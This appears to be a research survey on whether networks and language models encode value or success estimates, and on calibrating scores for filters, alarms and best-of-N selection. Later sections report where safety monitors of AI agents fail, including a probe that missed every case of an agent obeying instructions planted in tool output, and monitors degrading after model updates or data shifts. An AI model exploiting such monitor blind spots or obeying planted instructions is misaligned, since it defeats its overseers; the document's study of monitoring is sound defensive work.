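The most convincing test in the study could distinguish trained networks from untrained ones because it examined their activity directly, without fitting a regression to it. After an odour, an ideal observer has to allow for a drink up to 14 time steps later, while after a drink it can return to waiting after about 10. Hennig and colleagues measured how long each network's activity took to return to its resting state after each event. Trained networks of every size took longer after the odour, consistent with the ideal observer's beliefs,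 and untrained ones did not.

### Moving a probe to a new setting

Fitting a probe in one setting, then freezing it and applying it in another, limits what the probe itself adds. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did this with six language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions, recorded its activations at the end of each question, and averaged them separately for the questions it went on to answer correctly and incorrectly. The difference between the two averages is a direction in activation space, and a new question's score is how far the model's activations lie along that direction.

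The direction also worked on other factual questions, such as which country a city is in or when a person was born. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a question the model gets right scores higher than one it gets wrong, where 0.5 is guessing. On birth years, the frozen direction beat the best alternative by 0.10 to 0.22. The alternatives included the model's stated confidence and predictors that used only the text of the question. Just 160 questions were enough for robust results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the direction did little better than chance.

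The activations may still contain information about success on mathematics, despite the failure there. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on mathematics problems, and these mostly had an AUROC above 0.7 on such problems, though with other models. The failure more likely occurred because factual recall and calculation have separate signals. If so, neither signal would count as a general estimate of success by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity.

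Even the transfer between kinds of factual question is evidence only about how the scores rank answers, because applying any increasing function to the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged. A stricter test would fit the conversion from scores to probabilities on trivia questions and keep that fixed too. If a score of 2 means an 80 percent chance of being right about trivia, it should mean 80 percent for questions about cities. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not convert their scores, and they note that the method does not produce probabilities by default.

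In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) applied a direction much further from the setting in which they found it. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. Once the player has worked out that rule, success becomes certain when the dash appears in a new paragraph. They averaged the activations of Qwen3-8B after that point and subtracted the average before it. On 25 new rules, the resulting "value axis" separated text before and after the rule was satisfied with an AUROC above 0.95. However, text after that point also comes later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked only position could also pass this test.

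The results in other settings are harder to explain away. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, readings on the axis were lower in solutions where the model changed course with words like "Wait", and they fell sharply just before the change. The readings also separated answers the model would call correct from those it would not, with an AUROC above 0.75. That figure measures agreement with the model's stated opinion, which can be badly calibrated, and not with whether the answers were actually correct.

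A test by Jiang and colleagues on 225 programming problems raises more doubt about what the axis measures. They compared readings for correct programs with readings for damaged versions. Shuffling the lines lowered the reading by about one standard deviation, and replacing variable names with single letters lowered it by 0.69. Logical bugs and syntax errors had smaller effects. Since a program still works after its variables are renamed, a forecast of success should stay the same after renaming and fall when a bug is added. The axis therefore seems to respond at least partly to how orderly the code looks.

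### Changing activations and watching choices

A probe can accurately read a quantity that the network doesn't use. Taufeeque and colleagues trained several probes on the Sokoban network to predict parts of its plan. They altered the network's memory so that a probe gave a different reading, and recorded how often the agent's behaviour changed to match. The table gives accuracy as an F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect probe.

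| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1) | Behaviour changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probes for the next box and for the agent's direction were only moderately less accurate than the probe for box directions, but editing the activations along them had almost no effect. Editing the grids that hold the plan worked better than editing along the probes, though only slightly for boxes. On a more lenient measure, which counts an edit as successful if it can produce any of the alternative moves, edits to the box grids succeeded 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for edits along the box-direction probe. For the agent's direction, grid edits succeeded 53.2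 percent of the time and probe edits 20.7 percent. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also put weight on activations that merely accompany the plan.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in gpt-oss-20b. The model navigated a small maze described in text, reasoning before each move. A readout of its activations near the end of a stretch of reasoning predicted how decisively it favoured one move, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a prediction based on length. But when the researchers pushed those activations in a direction associated with a particular move, the model chose that move in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as after a push in a random direction. Replacing all the activations at that point with those from another decision worked in 20.8 percent of cases at best.

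Changing the text was far more effective than the pushes. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. The pushes were meant to change which move the model preferred, not how strongly it preferred it, and other edits might have worked. Their weak effect therefore does not prove that the model makes no use of its own decisiveness.

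Zeroing activations can have a large effect that is equally hard to interpret. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict from a language model's activations whether the model would solve a problem. They then zeroed the 1 percent of units in a layer that the probe relied on most, which they call value neurons. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2 to 20.3 percent, averaged over four layers tested one at a time. Zeroing random units left it at 74.6 percent. Zeroing the value neurons hardly changed performance on two tests of factual recall.

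The model evidently needs these units for mathematics. But a model that had only lost track of its chances of success should misjudge when to start again or give up, and there is no obvious reason why it should fail at four problems out of five. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and note that the chosen units may overlap with units that have unusually large activations and could matter for many other reasons. Their theoretical argument is also weaker than it looks. They start from the best softmax policy under an entropy bonus, and suggest that a capable policy may therefore encode value. But such a policy depends only on the differences in value between actions in the same state, so it can be optimal without any record of how good the state is.

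Jiang and colleagues' experiments come closer to changing the estimate alone. When they pushed Qwen3-8B's activations up the value axis, the model backtracked less often and more often agreed that a half-finished solution would succeed. Pushing the activations down had the opposite effects. The effect on agreement reversed when the model was asked whether the solution would be *incorrect*, so a general tendency to say "yes" does not explain the result.

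Even a push that works may not reproduce what normally happens in the model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that different interventions can have the same effect on behaviour, so the effect need not identify a unique internal representation. It asks whether a successful intervention recreates an activation that the model naturally uses. A push along the axis might, for example, make confident words more likely directly rather than by changing an estimate of success. The reading also drops naturally just before the model backtracks, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

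### Whether one number serves several decisions

Raising the model's reading on the value axis also made it write shorter programs with fewer comments, which would make sense if a confident programmer explains less. But when Jiang and colleagues raised the reading of one item in a user-supplied list, the model did not pick that item more often. They conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course of action, not how desirable an item is. In reinforcement learning terms, it behaves more like V(s), the value of a state, than Q(s, a), the value of taking a particular action in that state.

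Training can easily distort the reading as an estimate of V(s). Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer one word, such as "grapefruit", over the others in a list. The favoured word had the highest reading in 21 percent of tests before training, which is about chance, and in 36 percent afterwards. They then asked some of these models to use their favourite word when naming variables in a program. The models wrote fewer lines and comments, as they did after an upward push. Calling a variable "grapefruit" doesn't make a program more likely to work, so if the reading was a forecast of success, this training had corrupted it.

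Okcu and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by asking whether an agent's moves fit its own beliefs and values. They read the model's beliefs about its position from its activations with a probe. For the values, they fitted a function g to its moves, assuming a softmax choice between the squares that each move leads to. The belief-action gap is then how much expected value the chosen move loses compared with the best one:

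gap = max_a E[g(next square after a)] − E[g(next square after the chosen move)]

where E averages over the squares on which the model might believe it is standing. When the model had to move without reasoning, the gap averaged 0.47, and after reasoning it averaged 0.27. In a single known position, a gap of 0.47 would make the better move 1.6 times as likely as the chosen one. The beliefs that the probe recovered became less precise over the same period, so a clearer idea of its position does not seem to explain the improvement.

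These gaps depend on the fitted values, which predicted moves poorly. On new positions, g predicted 29 percent of moves before reasoning and 45 percent after it, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four directions. Each figure for the gap also relies on its own version of g, so part of the difference may come from the fits. Some cases need no fitting. In three of them, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then walked into it. The requirement that one belief guide different decisions is meant to exclude such cases, where information is available for answering a question but does not control the move.

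### Whether there is a value to find

All of these searches assume that the agent contains a single number for how good things are. Neuroscientists have argued for years about whether brains do. Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes, fire more strongly for options that an animal prefers. A common view is that the brain gives every option a value on one scale and then compares the values. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv argue that the brain may usually choose without such a scale.

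They argue that an agent can learn which action to take without learning what each action is worth. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The part of an actor-critic learner that picks actions may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always takes the third action, which is optimal, but the weights don't show that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first. The critic doesn't supply these values either, because it estimates the value of the whole situation, not of each action.

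Another argument comes from the original study of these neurons in monkeys, which found that they responded less to an option when it was paired with a better one than when it was paired with a worse one. Such a response reflects a comparison already made. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that other studies found more stable responses, and that the neurons might instead be adapting to the range of rewards on offer.

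Hayden and Niv describe an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues that shows how a relative scale affects people's choices. Participants learned to choose within a rewarding pair of options and within a punishing pair, and later chose between options from different pairs. Suppose the rewarding options win a coin 75 or 25 percent of the time, and the punishing options lose a coin 25 or 75 percent of the time. The worse rewarding option is then worth +0.25 on average and the better punishing option −0.25, yet participants tended to prefer the better punishing option. Their preference makes sense if each option is measured against the average of its own pair, which is +0.5 or −0.5, because the worse rewarding option then scores −0.25 and the better punishing option +0.25. The participants behaved as if each pair had its own offset, which led to worse choices only when they compared options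 from different pairs.

Hayden and Niv propose testing whether neurons carry an abstract value by presenting two offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice together and checking whether the neurons respond as they do to a single offer of 0.2. They knew of nobody who had done this. It would be a good test of whether the response depends on the total amount rather than on a particular picture or taste. But it would not establish the scale, because neurons that responded to the square of the amount would also pass. Averaging is a stricter test. If a situation leads with equal chance to two others with readings of 0.9 and 0.5, with no reward on the way and no discounting, its reading should be 0.7. A reading that passes for every such gamble is at least on an interval scale, and the test doesn't require fitting a probe to outcomes.

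Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that methods which learn a policy directly still need values. Each update depends on how well an action turned out, so the learner has to estimate the action's value, if only by adding up the rewards that followed it. It uses this estimate once and then discards it. Many laboratory tasks hide the need for this estimate because they end after one choice, so the immediate reward equals the value.

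The reply works for animals, since a brain has to do its own learning. It is weaker for a trained network, because a separate training program adds up the rewards and may leave behind only the policy. The use of values in training is therefore no reason to expect them in the finished network.

Fox and Loewenstein would rather question the assumptions that define value, such as indifference to risk. Suppose a risk-averse agent has to choose between a certain 5 points and an even chance of 0 or 10. Both options have an expected return of 5, so expected return can't explain why the agent takes the certain points. A probe fitted to returns could still accurately decode 5 for both options from the agent's activations, even though that quantity does not determine the agent's choice.

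## Using scores as filters, thresholds and alarms

A score can be useful to the people running a system even if the system's own choices don't depend on it. Developers use scores to pick answers, send doubtful cases to a reviewer and stop agents that seem to be failing. Some of these uses require a calibrated probability, but others require something much weaker.

| Use | Scale it needs | Changes that do no harm |
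|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers to one prompt | Ordinal, within the prompt | Any increasing function, even a different one for each prompt |
| Sending the day's 100 most suspicious cases to review | Ordinal, across all cases | Any increasing function, the same for every case |
| Raising an alarm above a fixed cut-off | Ordinal, plus one score whose meaning stays fixed | Any increasing function, if the cut-off moves with it |
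| Averaging scores from several models | Interval, with a common unit | Adding a constant to all of one model's scores |
| Weighing expected costs | Absolute | None |

Averaging scores from different models requires a common scale, because a model with a larger scale gets more weight. Suppose one model scores two answers 0.7 and 0.6, and another scores them 0.4 and 0.6. The averages are 0.55 and 0.60, so the second answer ranks higher. If we multiply the first model's scores by ten, the averages become 3.7 and 3.3, and the first answer ranks higher.

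Adding a constant to all of one network's scores can change which answer the rule picks if the rule also uses the spread of the scores. Some methods that *RewardUQ* covers lower an answer's average score when the networks' scores for it differ. Suppose one network gives answers A and B scores of 3 and 2, and another gives them 1 and 2. Both answers average 2, but only A's scores differ, so such a rule picks B. Adding 2 to both of the second network's scores turns them into 3 and 4. Both answers now average 3, but only B's scores differ, so the rule picks A.

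Designers can often choose a rule that relies less on the score's exact value. A router that sends the least confident fifth of questions to a larger model only needs scores that rank the questions, whereas a rule that sends every question with a confidence below 80 percent works as intended only if 80 percent still means the same thing next month.

### Base rates

Suppose an alarm's cut-off flags 90 percent of bad cases and 1 percent of good ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases in two settings.

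| | One case in ten is bad | One case in a thousand is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases | 1,000 | 10 |
| Bad cases flagged | 900 | 9 |
| Good cases flagged | 90 | about 100 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 91% | 8% |

The score ranks cases equally well in both settings, but a flagged case is much more likely to be bad in the first. If a missed bad case costs ten times as much as a review, reviewing the flagged cases in the first setting costs 990 units and saves 9,000. In the second it costs 109 and saves 90, so the alarm isn't worth having.

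The same shift applies to every score. Before anyone looks at the score, the odds of a bad case are 1 to 9 in the first setting and 1 to 999 in the second, which is lower by a factor of 111. A score that meant an even chance of a bad case in the first setting therefore means a 0.9 percent chance in the second. Someone who knows the new rate can correct the probabilities by subtracting log 111, or 4.7, from every log-odds. This works only if bad cases have become rarer but still get the same scores as before.

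Developers can cause such a shift by accident when they rebalance their data. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) let annotators reject all the answers to a prompt, and trained a reward model so that a score of zero means an even choice between the answer and rejection. By their formula, if annotators reject everything 20 percent of the time and a developer resamples the data to raise that rate to 50 percent, every score falls by log 4, or about 1.4. Many acceptable answers would then score below zero.

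### Fitting scores to outcomes

Recalibration fits a conversion from scores to probabilities after training. It needs labelled cases that the model did not train on. *Probability calibration*, a guide to the software library scikit-learn, explains that models do better on their training cases, so a conversion fitted to those would give probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

Even networks trained with a proper scoring rule can need this step. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues tracked an image classifier as it trained with the logarithmic rule. Late in training, its error rate on new images fell from 29 to 27 percent while its logarithmic loss on them got worse. Once a large network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident, but the added confidence isn't justified on new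 images.

Their preferred remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores for a case by one number T before the softmax. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest logarithmic loss on the held-out cases. Suppose a classifier's scores for two options always differ by 4, which means 98 percent confidence, but it is right only 80 percent of the time. The best T is 2.9, because a gap of 4/2.9 gives 80 percent confidence. Applying the same T to a later case with a gap of 2 lowers its confidence from 88 to 67 percent.

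Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that fitting the temperature T on a small sample is risky. If the model happens to get every held-out case right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fitted model assigns its top choice a probability of 1 in every case. A simple precaution is to keep T at 1 or above.

Temperature scaling keeps the order of the options within each case but can change how the cases rank by confidence. Suppose a model assigns 88 percent to its best answer on one question and divides the rest equally among ten others, while on a second question it splits 54 to 46 between two answers. With T = 2, its confidence in its best answer falls to 46 percent on the first question and 52 percent on the second. A reviewer who starts with the least confident case would now start with the first question instead of the second.

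With two options, temperature scaling also leaves a gap of zero at 50 percent, so it can't correct a shift in the base rate. Platt scaling can, because it fits two numbers:

p = σ(az + b)

Here z is the score, a corrects the unit and b corrects the offset. In the alarm example, b would fall by 4.7.

Isotonic regression sorts the cases by score and averages the results of neighbouring cases wherever the results would otherwise fall as the score rises. If five cases in order of score have results 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method doesn't assume a particular curve, so it can correct any increasing distortion, but it easily overfits small samples. It also gives some different scores the same probability, so the original scores are still needed for a full ranking.

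Conformal thresholds don't produce probabilities at all. They set a cut-off that limits the rate of false alarms. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used them to stop language models in the middle of a harmful or incorrect answer. The developer takes n good answers and picks the most sensitive cut-off for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where k is the number of good answers that would set off the alarm and ε is the false-alarm rate the developer will accept. With 99 good answers and a limit of 5 percent, k can be at most 4. The added 1 allows for the next good answer, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order if it comes from the same source.

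| Method | What it fits | Labelled data it needs | Effect on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | A modest sample that includes some errors | Keeps the order of options within a case |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | A modest sample of good and bad cases | Keeps the order of cases |
| Isotonic regression | A rising staircase | About 1,000 cases or more | Creates ties |
| Conformal threshold | One cut-off | For a 5 percent limit, at least 19 good cases | None |

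The conformal limit holds on average over all the samples the developer might have drawn, so a particular cut-off can exceed it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates how many good cases a developer needs to be 95 percent sure of a 5 percent limit. The strictest cut-off the data can support is the highest score among m good cases. It is too low only if none of the m cases scores in the top 5 percent of all good cases. The probability of that is 0.95^m, which drops below 5 percent at m = 59. In one of Gao's tests, only 23 independent good cases were available, so no cut-off qualified, and the monitor's false-alarm rate was zero only because it raised no alarms.

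### Counting alarms per task

An alarm has many chances to go off when an agent takes many steps. Gao calculates that with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per step, 40 percent of harmless ten-step tasks would set off at least one alarm if the steps were independent. If they aren't independent, the figure could be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent. An operator therefore can't work out how many tasks the alarm will interrupt from the per-step rate alone.

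The remedy is to calibrate on whole tasks. *StopLoss* (2026) describes a method for stopping agents' runs early when they seem likely to fail. The method takes the highest failure score from each successful run and sets the cut-off so that it would have stopped no more than a chosen share of those runs. With 90 successful runs and a limit of 5 percent, the cut-off could stop four, while the conformal rule would allow only three.

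*ConfGuard* (2026) compares calibrating on separate time windows with calibrating on whole machine histories, in a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance. The target was a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent. Calibrating on separate time windows gave an average rate of 9.8 percent on machines that ran until they failed. Calibrating on whole histories gave an average between 2.1 and 3.4 percent whenever the test machines came from the same source as the calibration machines.

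### What no conversion can repair

An increasing function that converts scores to probabilities can't correct a wrong order. Suppose three equally large groups of cases, with low, middle and high scores, succeed 30, 80 and 50 percent of the time. Isotonic regression assigns 65 percent to both the middle and high groups, which is wrong for both. A developer with plenty of data could assign each group its observed success rate instead, but cases within a group could still be in the wrong order.

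A conversion also can't add information that the score lacks, such as which kind of prompt an answer belongs to. Schirmer and colleagues compared two signals for spotting wrong solutions to mathematics problems by Mistral-7B, a small language model. When they allowed a false-alarm rate of about 30 percent, a separate model trained to check each step caught more than 90 percent of the wrong solutions, while Mistral-7B's own token probabilities caught about half. Both cut-offs met the limit on false alarms, so better calibration would not have removed the difference.

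### Good rankings with few detections

Developers usually report a monitor's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks cases overall. This can be a poor guide to how well an alarm will work, because an alarm depends only on the top of the ranking. If 10 of 100 good cases score above every bad case and the other 90 score below every bad case, the AUROC is 0.90. But an operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 5 percent of good cases has to set the cut-off among those ten top scores, and the alarm will miss every bad case.

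Gao found something close to this with a probe that used an agent's activations to predict whether it would carry out instructions planted in tool output it had read. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts. Gao then grouped ten attempts at the same task into one case and chose a cut-off to keep false alarms to at most 5 percent of cases. At that cut-off, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and therefore calls the evidence insufficient. Still, if the true detection rate were 10 percent, the probe would miss all 38 cases less than 2 percent of the time.

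Probes did much better on two other tasks, where adding them to the text clearly helped. The table compares monitors that used only text with those that also used activations, all with a 5 percent limit on false alarms.

| Task | AUROC with activations | Bad cases caught, text only | Bad cases caught with activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting high-stakes requests | 0.96 | 38% | 64% |
| Predicting that a model will refuse | 0.93 | 61% | 72% |

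"Bad" here means the cases the monitor is meant to detect. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained the monitor specifically for the top of the ranking. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at a 10 percent limit rose from 78 to 81 percent. At a 5 percent limit, the same approach reduced detection, so it is not yet reliable.

### Why a fit expires

Every method above assumes that future cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. In Gao's test with planted instructions, cut-offs meant for a 10 percent false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7 percent for one monitor and 20 percent for another. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, the chance of the first monitor raising that many false alarms would have been less than two in a thousand.

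*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a larger change for a guardrail that judges AI agents' replies by text similarity. The researchers set cut-offs that flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. On new legitimate tasks, the guardrail flagged 7.8 percent of one model's replies and 35.9 percent of the other's. Both the wording of the requests and the format of the documents had changed, so the test can't show which change mattered. The stricter cut-off reduced detections for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

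When the kind of data changes, the share of scores above a fixed cut-off can rise or fall. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), the intended 10 percent of new text from the same collection exceeded a probe's cut-off, but some other kinds of text exceeded it more often and others less often. The table lists these results beside those for the reward-model filter that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski applied to a new dataset.

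| Score | Share above the cut-off where developers set it | Share above it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gao's monitors, harmless cases | 10% (the target) | 18.7% and 20% |
| *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, legitimate replies | 0% | 7.8% and 35.9% |
| *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, all text | 10% | 3.8% to 12.7% |
| Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, all answers | 30% | 46% to 60% for five of six models |

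*Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns of the same problem with detectors calibrated on curated harmless prompts, since real users write differently. Developers can guard against this by calibrating on a sample of real traffic, but someone then has to label the sample.

Updating the model can do more damage than new cases, because it can distort the order of the scores as well as their scale. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models to detect, for example, harmful requests and personal data, then froze the probes and updated the models. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 43 to 54 percent of the combinations tested, compared with only 1 to 3 percent when the models' weights were stored at lower precision.

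A new calibration curve would not have helped, because AUROC depends only on order. But newly trained probes recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC, so the information had mostly survived. Duan repaired the original probes without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying each original probe to the mapped activations. For all 111 probes that needed repair, this either recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70. A developer would still have to check the cut-off afterwards, much as Stockfish's developers refit their scale for new networks.

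Training a system to get high scores also makes the earlier calibration curve unreliable. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the probability of each answer to a prompt by a factor that depends only on the answer's score, so the share of good answers among those with the same score stays the same for that prompt. But most answers now have scores that used to be rare. If one answer in a thousand scored above 5 before training, a calibration set of 1,000 answers contains about one of them, and the curve above 5 is little more than a guess. Real training also stops short of this best policy. It may reinforce a common, high-scoring flaw faster than a rare strength with the same score, which makes the old curve wrong even where there was plenty of data.

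An operator can check whether the conversion still holds by labelling a few recent cases and refitting it. Mattei and Loureiro trace this idea to a 1958 test by Cox, which finds the constant by which to multiply the forecasts' log-odds to best fit the outcomes. A value of 1 is consistent with calibration, and a value below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) turns such checks into a continuous test that raises an alarm when a model's error rate has risen too far above its original level, while limiting the chance of a false alarm.

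### Picking the best of many answers

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average quality of the pick as

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du

where u is an answer's rank among all possible answers to the prompt, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the average quality of answers with that rank. The scores themselves don't appear, so no increasing function of them can change the result.

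As N grows, the formula puts more weight on the top ranks. With 64 answers, the pick comes from the top 1 percent nearly half the time. Suppose the chance that an answer is correct equals its rank u, except that answers in the top 1 percent are always wrong. This reward model ranks almost all pairs sensibly, but its pick is usually wrong when N is large.

| Number of answers | 1 | 8 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
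| Chance that the pick is correct | 49% | 81% | 51% | 8% |

The optimizer's curse alone doesn't cause such a decline. It inflates the winner's score, but Gui and colleagues prove that a larger N never hurts if the scorer's errors are normally distributed and independent of quality. If large errors are somewhat more common, as in a Laplace distribution, a larger N eventually stops helping but does no harm. Best-of-N falls back to the level of a random pick as N grows only if very large errors are much more common, as in a Student-t distribution, because extreme scores then carry almost no information about quality. It can even do worse than random if the scorer makes its largest errors on the worst answers.

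Gui and colleagues looked for the problem in 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 answers to each prompt. In six combinations, all on the same programming task, the eighth of answers that the reward model ranked highest was worse than the average answer. One reward model was most accurate when choosing between two answers and 5.9 percentage points less accurate when choosing among 32. Three others did worse than a random pick even with two answers. When Gui and colleagues used half of the data to set a limit on the number of answers and tested it on the other half, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points in the six bad combinations. An ordinary measure of ranking accuracy was almost as good as their measure of the top ranks at predicting where a limit would help.

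Failures of this kind were uncommon with 32 answers, but that is little evidence about what happens with many more. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) used 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The gap between best-of-N and perfect selection often widened as the number of answers, N, grew, and in some settings accuracy fell.

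### The case for leaving scores alone

When a system only picks among answers to the same prompt, calibrating its scores is wasted effort. Temperature and Platt scaling would leave every pick the same, and isotonic regression could only turn some picks into ties. All three also need labelled data and must be repeated after updates. Those labels would be better used to check whether the top-ranked answers are the best, as Gui and colleagues did.

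A daily queue of the 100 most suspicious cases also works without calibration. But reviewers can't tell from the ranking that they could stop on a day when all 100 are false alarms, or that they should keep going on a day with 500 bad cases.

Best-of-N has the same limit, because it returns the least bad answer when all of them are bad. Adding a cut-off helps only if it is adjusted for N. If each bad answer has a 2 percent chance of scoring above the cut-off, the chance that at least one of 32 bad answers will is 48 percent. In Rho and Lee's experiments with film reviews, the number of unacceptable answers that best-of-N let through more than doubled between N = 1 and N = 32.

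Their alternative uses the score's zero point, which is set by annotators' rejections. The language model writes answers in small batches and stops when one scores above a calibrated threshold. If none does, the system can decline to answer or pass the request to a person. When tuned for reliability, the method produced 70 percent fewer unacceptable answers than ordinary best-of-N. When tuned for speed, it accepted the first answer that seemed good enough and was 22 percent faster on average.
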